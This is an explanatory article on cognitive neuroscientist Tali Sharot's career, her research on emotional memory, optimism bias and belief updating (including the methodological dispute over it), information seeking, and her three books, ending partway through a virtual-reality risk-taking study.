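# Tali Sharot: career, research on belief, books and work on human–AI interaction

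## Who is Tali Sharot, and how did her career develop?

Tali Sharot is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how the brain produces memories, beliefs and choices. She is a professor at University College London (UCL), where she directs the Affective Brain Lab, which studies how emotion and motivation shape what people believe and decide. Most readers know her for her work on the optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events in one's own future and underestimate the chance of bad ones. *Why humans look on the bright side* (Sharot, 2013) gives job loss and cancer as two risks that people badly underestimate for themselves. The subject matters to anyone who has to judge a risk, such as an investor or a patient putting off a check-up, and Sharot has written about it for a wide public in three books. Since about 2023, her lab has also run experiments on how AI systems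 change the judgement of the people who use them.

Sharot grew up in Israel and received a BA in psychology and economics from Tel Aviv University in 1998, according to the CV on the Max Planck UCL Centre's page *Tali Sharot* (some biographies give 1999). She worked in the financial industry before turning to neuroscience, according to the bookseller Porchlight Books' author page *Tali Sharot*. She then moved to New York University (NYU), where she completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience in 2006 under Elizabeth Phelps, a psychologist whose laboratory studied how emotion affects memory. Sharot was living in New York on 11 September 2001, and people's later memories of that day prompted her first research question.

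### Emotion and the feeling of remembering

In 1977 the psychologists Roger Brown and James Kulik coined the term "flashbulb memories" for people's recollections of shocking public events, because these often seem as complete as a photograph. But vividness is a poor guide to accuracy. In *How (and Why) Emotion Enhances the Subjective Sense of Recollection*, Phelps and Sharot (2008) describe a study by Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin of students' memories of 11 September. The students lost details of that day about as fast as details of ordinary events, but their confidence and sense of vividness faded only for the ordinary events.

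How strongly people feel they remember something can therefore differ from how accurately they remember it, and emotion seems to affect the feeling more. In her doctoral work, Sharot investigated what happens in the brain when emotion has this effect. She used a standard method, the remember/know test, in which volunteers look at a series of emotional and neutral photographs and later see them again mixed with new ones. Volunteers who recognise a photograph answer "remember" if they recall details of the first viewing, and "know" if the picture is merely familiar.

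Sharot, Mauricio Delgado and Phelps published an experiment in 2004 in which people made these judgements during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells by a few seconds. It can show where activity rises during a task but cannot, by itself, show that the activity causes what the person does.

For emotional photographs, activity in the amygdala, which is important for processing emotion, was higher when people answered "remember" than when they answered "know". Activity in the parahippocampal cortex, which is involved in storing and retrieving the details of scenes, did not differ between the two answers. For neutral photographs, activity differed between the answers in the parahippocampal cortex but not in the amygdala. Phelps and Sharot take this as evidence that people make the same judgement through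 different mental processes, which the answers alone could not have shown. The volunteers were also somewhat more likely to "recognise" a photograph they had never seen if it was emotional.

Sharot also studied memories of events outside the laboratory. In 2004 she and her colleagues scanned 24 New Yorkers while they recalled the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, for comparison, personal events from that summer, HealthDay reported in *Proximity to Site Fosters 'Flashbulb' Memory of 9/11*. Some had been in Downtown Manhattan, close to the World Trade Center, during the attacks, and others had been a few miles away in Midtown. Sharot and colleagues (2007) found that only the Downtown group showed a selective rise in amygdala activity when recalling the attacks, and that only this group experienced those memories as emotionally heightened compared with their other memories from that year. About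 half of the participants had exceptionally vivid recollections, including sounds and smells, and distance from the site was the best predictor of who did, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Remembers 9/11*.

As in the photograph experiment, the scans showed more activity in the amygdala and less in the parahippocampal cortex when recollection was more intense. The study included only 24 people, who were not randomly assigned to a district. Phelps and Sharot suggest that those nearest the towers may have been the most emotionally aroused that day, which could explain the pattern. The finding concerns how the memories felt and doesn't show how accurate they were.

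Phelps and Sharot favour a two-step explanation for why emotion strengthens the feeling of remembering more than memory for the facts. Attention narrows to the centre of an emotional scene, so the person takes in fewer of the surrounding details. The amygdala then strengthens the storage of the details that were noticed. The person is left with a few very strong details and takes their strength as a sign that the whole memory is good. With a neutral scene, the feeling of remembering seems to depend more on how many details come back. Phelps and Sharot also speculate about an evolutionary reason: someone who meets a dangerous animal needs to act at once, and gains little from recalling which part of the forest the last one was in.

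Sharot tested the second step after she moved to London. Storage takes time, so the advantage of emotional memories should grow with delay. It should also be smaller in people with damage to the hippocampus, the structure next to the amygdala that helps to form and keep memories of events. In *How Emotion Strengthens the Recollective Experience* (2007), Sharot, Verfaellie and Yonelinas showed 35 volunteers 120 photographs, half of them emotional, on each of two consecutive days, and gave them a surprise test minutes after the second session. Emotion made no difference to overall accuracy, but it raised the share of photographs that people recognised with high confidence, and the increase was larger for photographs from the day before.

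The results for the second prediction were less clear. In 19 healthy people, emotion increased only the "remember" answers. In five patients with amnesia, it increased "know" answers about as much, so emotional pictures felt more familiar to them without helping them recall seeing the pictures before. Five patients provide only weak evidence, but the result counts against a simple version of the theory. Sharot, Verfaellie and Yonelinas concluded that the hippocampus accounts for only part of emotion's effect on memory.

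### From remembering to imagining

Sharot has said she came to optimism research by accident. In her 2011 TIME essay *The Optimism Bias*, adapted from her first book, she recalls being struck by how sure people were of memories of the September 11 attacks that were full of errors. In one survey across the United States, people's accounts 11 months later agreed with their first accounts only 63 per cent of the time. Some memory researchers had proposed that such errors occur because the brain's memory system did not evolve only to replay the past. Its main job may be to imagine the future by recombining pieces of old experience, a process that sometimes drops a detail or inserts a wrong one.

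To test the idea, Sharot scanned volunteers while they imagined future events and while they recalled past ones. She chose everyday events and expected dull answers, but volunteers imagined pleasant scenes without being told to. Asked to imagine a haircut, one pictured cutting off hair grown for years to donate to a charity for children with cancer, with friends there to celebrate and lunch afterwards at a favourite restaurant. Another imagined a flight with a long nap and applause for the pilot at the end.

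She tells these anecdotes in a general-interest essay, as the start of an inquiry. The formal experiment, which she ran with Phelps and others, shifted her research from memory to beliefs about the future. *Nature* published it as *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias* (2007). The amygdala, which had also featured in her memory research, was one of the two regions where activity rose when people imagined good events.

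### London and the Affective Brain Lab

Sharot held postdoctoral posts at Harvard in 2005–2006 and at NYU in 2006–2007. She then moved to the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging at UCL on a British Academy fellowship and stayed until 2011. The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, funded her next through a Career Development Fellowship from 2011 to 2017 and a Senior Research Fellowship from 2019. She became an associate professor in UCL's Department of Experimental Psychology in 2014 and Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience there in 2018. Since 2020 she has also been a professor at the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research. Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models of learning and choice to study mental illness.

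Sharot founded the Affective Brain Lab, according to TIME's author note *Tali Sharot and Cass R. Sunstein*, but neither she nor the lab seems to have published a founding date. A plausible guess is 2011, when her Career Development Fellowship began, since such grants help researchers become independent.

The Affective Brain Lab's main interests, according to its *About* page, are "human decision making, information processing, belief formation and motivation". Much of this work concerns belief updating, the change a person makes to an estimate or opinion after receiving new information. If someone puts the chance of a burglary at 20 per cent, hears that the average is 30 and moves to 25, they have updated by five points. The lab's work also depends on the difference between bias and noise. Bias is error in one direction, like a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many. Noise is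 random scatter, like a scale that shows too much one morning and too little the next, so averaging many readings reduces it but does not reduce bias.

Most of the lab's studies begin with a behavioural task in which volunteers make estimates or choices. The researchers then use computational models to estimate things they can't observe directly, such as how strongly a person reacts to good news compared with bad. The lab also uses brain imaging, virtual reality, drugs that alter brain chemistry, and software that analyses the language of the web pages people visit.

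Sharot's Senior Research Fellowship combines her methods to study information seeking, the choice of whether to find something out. Its premise is that people with depression or anxiety may seek information in unusual ways. According to 360Giving's grant record, *Information-seeking in health and disease*, Sharot had designed tasks that separate several reasons for wanting to know something, including whether the news is likely to be good, how uncertain the person is, and whether the answer would be useful. She planned to give these tasks to people with different psychiatric symptoms to see which reasons they weigh too heavily or too lightly. In other experiments, she would combine drugs with brain scans to find out whether this weighting depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger that malfunctions in several of these conditions.

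Wellcome awarded £1,622,804 for this work in November 2018. The grant record gives a planned end date of April 2026, but her CV lists the fellowship as ending in 2024. The Max Planck UCL Centre's *Affective Brain Group* (2026) still listed it as the group's funding in July 2026. In March 2025, Wellcome awarded a larger grant, a Discovery Award of £3,518,821, to study why people enjoy mental activities such as reading and solving puzzles. The Affective Brain Lab announced it in *New grant awarded*.

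Besides Sharot, the Affective Brain Lab's *People* page lists four postdoctoral researchers and six doctoral students. Three of the ten work on AI. Moshe Glickman and Amber Düttmann study how interacting with AI affects human thinking, and Eva Schmidt, a visiting student, studies how AI influences the emotional side of decisions. Glickman has since accepted an assistant professorship at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Former members include Neil Garrett, now at the University of East Anglia, and Caroline Charpentier, now at the University of Maryland. The lab belongs to UCL's Minds and Machines Initiative, which runs a doctoral programme.

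### The MIT post, offices and public work

Many biographies, including one from TIME and the World Economic Forum's *Tali Sharot*, describe her as a professor at UCL and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences directory lists her as an Adjunct Professor, which at American universities usually means a part-time or secondary appointment for someone whose main post is elsewhere. The directory gives no start date, but she was on the department's faculty by August 2022, according to a biography from that month, the Max Planck UCL Centre's *Tali Sharot* (2022). The role is more than a courtesy title, since her Affective Brain Lab describes itself as based at both UCL and MIT and tells applicants that it can take postdoctoral researchers with American funding.

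Sharot is head section editor for neuroscience at the journal *Science Advances*, where she was previously a deputy editor. She is also a former president of the Society for Neuroeconomics; neuroeconomics combines brain research with the economics of choice. The British Psychological Society gave its book award to *The Optimism Bias* in 2014 and to *The Influential Mind* in 2018. She gave her first TED talk, *The optimism bias* (2012), at TED2012. Her two TED talks have together had more than 17 million views, according to the Affective Brain Lab's *Prof. Tali Sharot*. She has also advised companies and government projects and sat on several company boards. The accounting and consulting firm EY lists her as an EY Fellow on its page *Tali Sharot*.

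## What has her research found about optimism, belief and information seeking?

When Sharot's early volunteers pictured a haircut or a flight, they tended to imagine happy scenes without being asked to. For *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias*, she and her colleagues at NYU prompted people with both good and bad events and compared their brain activity. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner saw cues such as "winning an award" or "the end of a romantic relationship", and for each one they either recalled a past event or imagined a future one. They later rated each event, for example on how vivid it was, and filled in a questionnaire that measures optimism as a personality trait. The sample was small, with 15 people according to *Depression’s Flip Side Shares its Circuitry*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health. The science writer Ed Yong (2009), in *The neuroscience of optimism*,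 gives 18, perhaps because some scans were unusable.

The volunteers expected good events to happen sooner than bad ones and imagined them more vividly. They also tended to see good events through their own eyes, Yong reports, and were more likely to watch bad ones as an outsider would. The two regions that were more active for good future events than for bad ones were the amygdala and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps regulate emotional responses. Activity in the two regions was also more closely linked when people imagined good events. People who scored higher on the optimism questionnaire showed a larger difference in activity between good and bad events in the cingulate region, but not in the amygdala.

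Reuters covered the study under the headline "Brain regions responsible for optimism located", which claims far more than fMRI can show. The blogger Neurocritic (2007), in *my amygdala is very optimistic today*, objected that earlier research had linked high activity in the same two regions to rumination, the habit of dwelling on bad things. Activity in both regions was also lower when people imagined bad future events than when they imagined good ones or recalled past events of either kind. The scans may therefore reflect people avoiding thoughts of a bad future as much as being drawn to thoughts of a good one. A later brain study, *Optimistic people are all alike*, found that optimists imagined good events as more distinct from bad ones than less optimistic people did, which is compatible with this interpretation.

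### Good news and bad news

A habit of imagining happy futures could explain where optimistic beliefs come from, but not how they last when people keep meeting facts that contradict them. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan proposed that people use those facts selectively. They tested this on 19 volunteers aged 19 to 27, using 80 unpleasant events such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease.

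For each event, the volunteer estimated the chance that it would happen to them, then saw the average chance for someone living in similar circumstances. In a second session straight afterwards, they estimated the same risks again. The researchers compared the change between the two estimates with the error in the first, meaning its distance from the average. An average lower than the first estimate counted as good news, and a higher one as bad news.

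Asymmetric updating means changing a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news. Suppose Anna puts her chance of having her car stolen at 40 per cent and Ben puts his at 20. Both then learn that the average is 30, so each was wrong by 10 points. This is good news for Anna, who lowers her estimate by eight points to 32, and bad news for Ben, who raises his by only two points to 22.

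Fifteen of the 19 volunteers changed their estimates more after good news. For every extra point of error, estimates moved by an average of 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 points after bad news, and all 19 volunteers showed a difference in that direction. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting can't explain the result. A preference for low numbers can't explain it either, because on half the trials people estimated the chance that the event would not happen.

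The scans suggested where the asymmetry might arise. Several regions, including parts of the left and middle frontal cortex, became more active as good-news errors grew. Activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus tracked bad-news errors, but more weakly in the more optimistic volunteers. That comparison involved 11 people with high optimism scores and eight with low ones, so it is much less secure than the behavioural result. Sharot, Korn and Dolan also caution that they studied reactions to statistics about possible events. People may learn differently when they experience an event, such as a burglary, than when they read how common it is.

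### Could unbiased people produce the same result?

Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Geoffrey Bird, Caroline Catmur and Ulrike Hahn argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the task itself creates the asymmetry, and that a perfectly rational person could give the same answers as an optimist.

Their argument depends on the difference between a person's own risk and the average risk. Someone who locks her car in a garage has good reason to think it is less likely to be stolen than the average car. When she learns the true average, she should work out what it implies for a car kept in a locked garage, rather than simply move her estimate towards it.

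Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 20 per cent is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A person's likelihood ratio is their own odds divided by the odds they assign to the average person. A ratio of 0.5 means they believe their own odds are half the average. An unbiased person who learns the true average converts it to odds and multiplies by this ratio to get their new odds.

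If Anna and Ben both have ratios of 0.5, each should put their own odds at half the average. The true average risk of 30 per cent is odds of about 0.43, and half of that is 0.21, or a risk of about 18 per cent. Anna should therefore drop 22 points from 40, and Ben should drop two points from 20. The task scores Anna as responding strongly to good news and Ben as moving the wrong way after bad news, although he has made no mistake. Ben's first estimate of 20 per cent implies that he believed the average was 33 per cent, so the true figure was good news for him and the task misclassified it as bad.

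Asking people to estimate the average would fix the misclassification but not the whole problem. With the same ratio of 0.5, someone who starts at 50 per cent should lower their estimate by 32 points, and someone who starts at 10 per cent should raise theirs by eight. Both started 20 points from the average, and the task would now classify both correctly, but they would still look like optimists because the first change is larger than the second.

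Most people can have ratios below one without being biased, because most are safer than average when a few carry most of the risk. In a group of 100, for example, 10 smokers might each have a 32 per cent chance of a disease and 90 non-smokers a 2 per cent chance. The average is then 5 per cent, and the 90 non-smokers are right to say that their risk is lower. Harris and Hahn had made a related argument about rare events before the dispute over updating, and *Unrealistic comparative optimism* takes it up. In four of its experiments, people compared their own risk of something bad with another person's, and none of the four showed any sign of optimism.

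Shah and colleagues also ran five experiments and found no evidence of a bias. One used positive events. If the asymmetry comes from wanting good news, people should readily raise their estimates when a pleasant event turns out to be more likely than they thought. Shah and colleagues reported that people instead lowered their estimates more than they raised them, which looks like pessimism but is what they should do if the asymmetry comes from the arithmetic.

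### The reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered that these problems are possible but make little difference in practice. Two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own. When the researchers used those estimates to classify the news as good or bad, few trials changed category and the asymmetry remained.

To address the critics' arithmetic, Garrett and Sharot reanalyzed data from 32 people. The average likelihood ratio was 1.12, not reliably different from one, the value at which an unbiased person shows no asymmetry. The simulated people in the critics' paper averaged 0.70. The real people also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good.

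The average ratio is less reassuring than it looks. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 differ from one by the same factor in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25, so the average can be slightly above one even when many people think they are safer than others. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that people in this data set did, on average, rate their own risk below the typical person's. The direct comparison with Bayes' rule is better evidence because it uses each person's own ratio on each trial.

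Garrett and Sharot attributed the pessimism about positive events instead to flaws in the critics' figures. Real statistics for such events hardly exist, and they say the critics made theirs up, for events such as attending a friend's birthday party. Most of the figures were also low. When figures cluster near the bottom of a scale, people who guess too high have further to move than people who guess too low. Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments with each list of events, in which simulated participants moved a random distance towards the figure they saw. The critics' lists produced a false bias every time, optimistic for negative events and pessimistic for positive ones. Lists centred on the middle of the scale produced one in about 5 per cent of runs, the rate expected by chance.

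They then ran a new experiment with a balanced list of events. To get real statistics, they asked 227 people which of 100 everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and chose 54 for the task. Another 142 people estimated their chance of experiencing each one in the coming month. For negative events, such as an argument with a relative, estimates moved by 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad. For positive events, they moved by 8.71 and 7.79 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one for positive events was less than one point.

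Later evidence of optimistic updating about positive events is no stronger. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people updated by 12.49 points after good news about negative events and 7.98 points after bad news. For positive events, they updated by 7.82 points after either kind of news. The study wasn't precise enough to establish that the two kinds of event differ, but it doesn't support an optimistic asymmetry for positive ones.

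### Events that are neither good nor bad

Three of the 2016 critics and a new colleague, Jason Burton, reasoned that if a wish for good news drives the asymmetry, it should disappear when people don't care whether the event happens. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) used neutral events in four experiments, three with 100 people and one with 200. They reported that people still changed their estimates more when they learned that an event was less likely than they had thought, an asymmetry that would be hard to call optimism because the news was neither good nor bad.

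Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed the result on two grounds. The averages again clustered low, at about 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, which favours downward changes. The main statistical analysis also assumed that the effect was the same size in everyone, which makes false positives more likely. Three of the four other analyses in the critics' supplement found no significant effect when Garrett and Sharot pooled all 500 participants. But those three only just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off, with p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, and the fourth was clearly significant. These results weakly support the critics and do not prove that the effect is absent.

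Garrett and Sharot also repeated the experiment with 100 new people and a balanced list of 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The main comparison showed no difference between upward and downward changes. Two secondary analyses showed larger upward changes, and a third showed larger downward changes, as Burton and colleagues had reported. FORRT's *Optimism where there is none*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the neutral-event study, and nobody outside the dispute has settled it.

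The critics have established that the task can make rational people look optimistic, and that the choice of events matters a great deal. Garrett and Sharot accept the second point, and their case against the neutral-event study depends on it. They have shown that an asymmetry for unpleasant events remains when the statistics are balanced and when belief updates are compared with Bayes' rule. A real effect is therefore more likely than not for negative events, at least in healthy people. It is less clear whether this effect comes from a desire for good news. In *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, the main pattern was "conservatism", a general tendency to revise beliefs less than the evidence warrants.

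More recent work outside the standard list of personal risks has found smaller effects. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro‐environmental behaviour*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel gave people climate forecasts and found that they responded slightly more to good news than to bad news. A second study with fewer people did not show this difference.

### When the asymmetry disappears

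In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues suggested that people's tendency to give less weight to bad news than to good depends on how safe they feel. The researchers told 19 volunteers that they would have to give a filmed speech on a surprise topic in front of judges, and gave them hard mathematics problems. Another 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems. Both groups then estimated their risk of 40 unpleasant events in the usual way.

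Only the calm group showed the familiar tendency to use good news more than bad. Threat increased people's use of bad news but barely changed their use of good news. People whose anxiety and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose most also used bad news most. The speech had nothing to do with burglary or card fraud, so the threat seems to have changed how people handled bad news in general. Garrett and colleagues found a similar link with anxiety in 28 Colorado firefighters who did the task on duty.

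This experiment also bears on the dispute with Shah and colleagues. The researchers randomly chose who would expect the speech, and both groups faced the same kinds of events, so a skewed list of events alone would have produced an asymmetry in both. However, the groups were small, and the people expecting the speech had given lower first estimates on the trials where they later received good news. The result held when the researchers adjusted for that difference.

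The pandemic provided a less controlled test of the effect of threat. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, 58 people who did the task outside the pandemic showed the asymmetry, but it faded in the 65 who did it during the pandemic. This was partly because people made less use of good news, whereas the laboratory threat had made them use bad news more. Depression also seems to remove the asymmetry. For positive and negative events combined, the depressed group in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* updated by 9.62 points after good news and 10.80 after bad, a difference that could be due to chance.

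### Deciding what to know

In all these experiments, the researchers decide what people learn, but in ordinary life people can often choose, and some would rather not know. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know* (2020), Sharot and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, propose that people estimate, not necessarily consciously, how much a piece of information would help them act, how it would make them feel, and how much it would improve their understanding of the world. Each estimate can be positive or negative, and people combine the three into an overall value. They seek the information if that value is positive and avoid it if it is negative.

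Suppose someone is offered a genetic test for a disease that has no treatment, and rates the result at 0 for action, minus 2 for feeling and plus 3 for understanding. If all three count equally, the total is plus 1 and the person takes the test. Someone who gives the same ratings but counts feeling twice as much reaches minus 1 and declines. Under the theory, then, people may avoid information because they have weighed its value, not simply because they lack curiosity. The theory also predicts that people will differ in their weights, and Sharot tries to measure these differences in her research on mental health.

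Christopher Kelly and Sharot tested the theory in *Individual differences in information-seeking* (2021), with 543 people across five experiments. Participants rated how much they wanted to know various facts about their health, their finances or how others saw them. They also rated how useful each fact would be, how they would feel on learning it, and how often they thought about the subject. All three of these ratings helped predict what people wanted to know. People weighted them differently, and each person's weighting stayed fairly stable over time. The experiments tested the part of the theory about understanding least directly, because how often someone thinks about a subject is only a rough measure of how much a fact would improve their understanding.

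### Using other people's opinions

People can also receive information and fail to use it. Andreas Kappes, Sharot and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength* (2020) with 42 people working in pairs. Each person judged whether a house's asking price was above or below a given amount and bet money on the answer. They then saw their partner's judgement and bet, and could change their own bet.

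A large bet signals confidence, so it should influence people whether or not their partner agrees with them. When partners agreed, people raised their own bets more if the other person had bet heavily, but when they disagreed, the size of the other person's bet made much less difference. Activity in the posterior medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in revising decisions, also tracked the strength of the partner's opinion less closely when the two disagreed. People similarly made less use of bad news in the 2011 experiment.

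## What do her three books argue, and on what evidence?

Sharot has drawn on this research in three books for general readers, the first two of which won the British Psychological Society's book award.

### *The Optimism Bias* (2011)

Most people expect a better future than the evidence supports, and Sharot argues in *The Optimism Bias* that on balance this does them good. She bases her explanation of why the error survives partly on the finding that people make more use of good news than bad, which Shah and colleagues later disputed, and partly on an evolutionary argument from the biologist Ajit Varki. Humans can picture the future in detail, so they know that they will die. Varki reasoned that this knowledge would have paralysed our ancestors unless a habit of playing it down had evolved alongside it. This argument is very hard to test. It also concerns the fear of death, and a person could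 put death out of mind and still judge the odds of divorce or burglary accurately.

Sharot writes that looking forward to something is pleasant in itself and that hope lowers stress. People who expect to succeed also try harder, which makes success more likely. But people who expect to stay healthy may skip check-ups, and those who expect their income to rise may save too little. She advises staying hopeful and taking precautions anyway, such as buying health insurance.

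Sharot compares optimism to red wine, because a glass is harmless but a bottle is hazardous. The analogy comes from the economists Manju Puri and David Robinson, whose 2007 paper *Optimism and Economic Choice* measured optimism by comparing how long Americans expected to live with life-table figures. Moderate optimists worked harder and saved more than other people, while extreme optimists managed their money imprudently. The survey can't show that optimism caused either pattern. People who expect a long life have a good reason to save, whatever their temperament.

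Her claims about health need more caution. In her TIME essay, Sharot cites a study in which pessimistic cancer patients under 60 were more likely to die within eight months than other patients of similar age and health. In that study, *Pessimism, Age, and Cancer Mortality* (1996), Richard Schulz and colleagues followed 238 people receiving radiotherapy to relieve their symptoms. Pessimism predicted death only in the younger patients, and optimism, measured separately, did not predict survival. Some patients may also have been pessimistic because they sensed how ill they were. Sharot reports the result correctly, but it is weak support for the idea that optimism prolongs life. In *Positive Psychology in Cancer Care* (2010), a broader critique of positive psychology rather than of Sharot's book, the psychologists James Coyne and Howard Tennen argued that researchers had no good evidence that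 a positive outlook slows cancer.

### *The Influential Mind* (2017)

Sharot opens her second book with a 2015 Republican presidential debate. Ben Carson, a neurosurgeon, said research had found no link between vaccines and autism. Donald Trump answered with a story about a child who became ill after an injection. Sharot knew the evidence, but she writes that Trump's story still alarmed her.

She therefore argues that people who want to change minds rely too much on facts. Listeners judge new evidence by what they already believe, and intelligent listeners can use their reasoning skills to explain it away. Sharot recommends starting from something both sides want. For example, a doctor might tell a parent who is hesitant about vaccines how they protect the child from measles, instead of arguing about autism. She also advises persuaders to convey the emotion they want others to feel, and to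 make people curious by showing them how the information could help them.

Sharot also recommends giving people a sense of control. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (2017), Sharot, Sunstein and Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez tested how much people value control. Volunteers could make a series of choices for money themselves or pay someone else to make them. They chose for themselves more often than someone who only wanted the most money would have, even after the researchers allowed for overconfidence.

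Sharot argues that promising an immediate reward works better than a threat for getting people to act, while threats work better for stopping them from acting. Her main practical example is hand-washing at a New York hospital, which Donna Armellino and colleagues (2012) studied in *Using High-Technology to Enforce Low-Technology Safety Measures*. Cameras in an intensive care unit showed that staff cleaned their hands less than 10 per cent of the times they should have. The hospital then put up electronic boards that showed staff how well they were doing. Over the next 16 weeks the rate was about 82 per cent, and it stayed high for more than a year.

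A change that large and lasting is unlikely to be chance. But the study compared one unit with itself at an earlier date, and besides praising people, the boards displayed a score that colleagues could see, and managers received reports. Some staff may have washed their hands to avoid embarrassment, which is closer to a threat than a reward. The study is good evidence for immediate feedback, but it doesn't show that reward works better than threat, because no group received threats instead.

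Sharot warns in the book of a "boomerang effect", in which contrary facts make people hold their original view more firmly. The strongest evidence against this comes from *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), in which the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 people corrections on 52 political issues and found no such effect. On average, people moved towards the facts. A weaker version of Sharot's claim still holds, because people can accept a fact without changing what they want. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Wood, Porter, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his statements but liked him no less.

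### *Look Again* (2024)

Sharot wrote her third book with Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who had developed the theory of information seeking with her. Sunstein ran the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama, according to TIME, and is also known for *Nudge*, which he wrote with the economist Richard Thaler. The Affective Brain Lab lists five papers that he and Sharot wrote together between 2017 and 2022.

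*Look Again* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2024) is about habituation, a weakening response to something constant or repeated. Habituation is why people stop smelling their own homes. Sharot and Sunstein argue that it also makes people stop enjoying a good job or relationship and get used to dirty air and authoritarian government. It is useful because it frees attention for whatever is new and might be dangerous, but it also leads people to do nothing about bad conditions they no longer notice.

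The remedy is to "dishabituate", or recover the lost response, by changing one's surroundings, rules or company for a while, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Look Again*. Kirkus Reviews (2023) adds that travel is not essential, and that an unusual book or new acquaintances can help. A review quoted on Little, Brown's page for the book sums up another piece of advice as "chopping up the good and swallowing the bad whole". This follows from the theory, because a break lets the response recover, which should make a pleasant experience better and an unpleasant one worse. Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis (2008) found both effects in *Interrupted Consumption*, using massages and irritating noise, although people had predicted the opposite.

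### Do small lies grow into large ones?

Sharot told Gledhill (2024), in *Just because we are used to something, doesn’t make it OK*, that the idea for the book grew out of research on lying, an experiment she published in 2016 with Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro and Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist at Duke University. They needed volunteers to lie many times, by choice, without having to admit it.

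Each volunteer advised a partner on how much money was in a glass jar of pennies. The volunteer saw a large photograph for three seconds and knew that every jar held between £15 and £35. The partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, supposedly saw a smaller picture for one second and relied on the advice. In one block of 60 judgements, both people stood to earn more if the partner guessed accurately. In other blocks, the researchers privately told the volunteer that the payments had changed, for example so that the volunteer would earn more if the partner guessed too high.

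The researchers measured each lie by comparing a volunteer's advice about the same jar under different payment rules. Someone who said £22 when the rules rewarded honesty and £30 when they rewarded exaggeration had lied by £8. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 25 did the task in an fMRI scanner.

Volunteers exaggerated by an average of £7.11 when this helped them at their partner's expense, and by £12.84 when it helped both. In both cases, the exaggeration grew over the block. Volunteers stayed honest when exaggerating would have helped their partner at their own expense.

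The researchers ran a second experiment with 25 new people to test whether lies grow only when the liar benefits. Lies that helped only the volunteer grew, but lies that helped only the partner, at no cost to the volunteer, did not grow reliably. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to make lies grow. To make sure volunteers weren't simply getting used to the money, the researchers varied the sum at stake at random and showed it to nobody, so a bigger lie did not reliably bring a bigger reward.

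In the scans, the researchers focused on brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. When lying helped the volunteer at the partner's expense, activity in these areas for a lie of a given size was lower late in the block than early on. A larger drop in activity, relative to the lie's size in pounds, from one judgement to the next predicted a larger increase in the lie on the following judgement.

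The order of events fits the idea that a fading emotional response lets people tell bigger lies. But both brain results come from 25 people and only modestly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The amygdala also responds to many things, so a drop in its activity is indirect evidence of less guilt or unease. In *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) called the growth in lying small and asked for firmer evidence that emotion was involved. They suggested measuring bodily arousal during the task and asking people how they felt.

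Later evidence on whether lies grow is mixed. In the second experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, 46 people rolled dice in private and reported the results for money while memorising strings of letters. Their reports did not become more dishonest over time, even when only one randomly chosen roll counted, as in the penny-jar task. The experiment is a weak test of the 2016 result because people lied very little to begin with and nobody could report more than a six.

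*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reanalyses data from the 25 people who did the penny-jar task in the scanner. Reeck and Ariely counted those who lied without a break through the last tenth of a block. When lying helped the volunteer and harmed the partner, 52 per cent lied this way, compared with 8 per cent when it cost the volunteer money. Reeck and Ariely suggest that some people stop weighing each decision and simply cheat. If so, the smooth rise in the average could partly reflect people switching to constant lying at different moments. The reanalysis is not an independent replication, because it shares both its data and an author with the original paper.

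### Walking the plank

*Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports that, until 2025, only the penny-jar experiment had directly measured how emotional habituation relates to decisions, citing the literature review in *Look Again*. The paper's own experiment tested whether habituation is also related to decisions about physical risk. Volunteers wore a virtual reality headset and rode a virtual lift to a plank hundreds of feet above a city, while a real plank lay under their feet on the laboratory floor. They had 15 turns, each with 20 seconds to do as they liked. Before each turn, they rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10.

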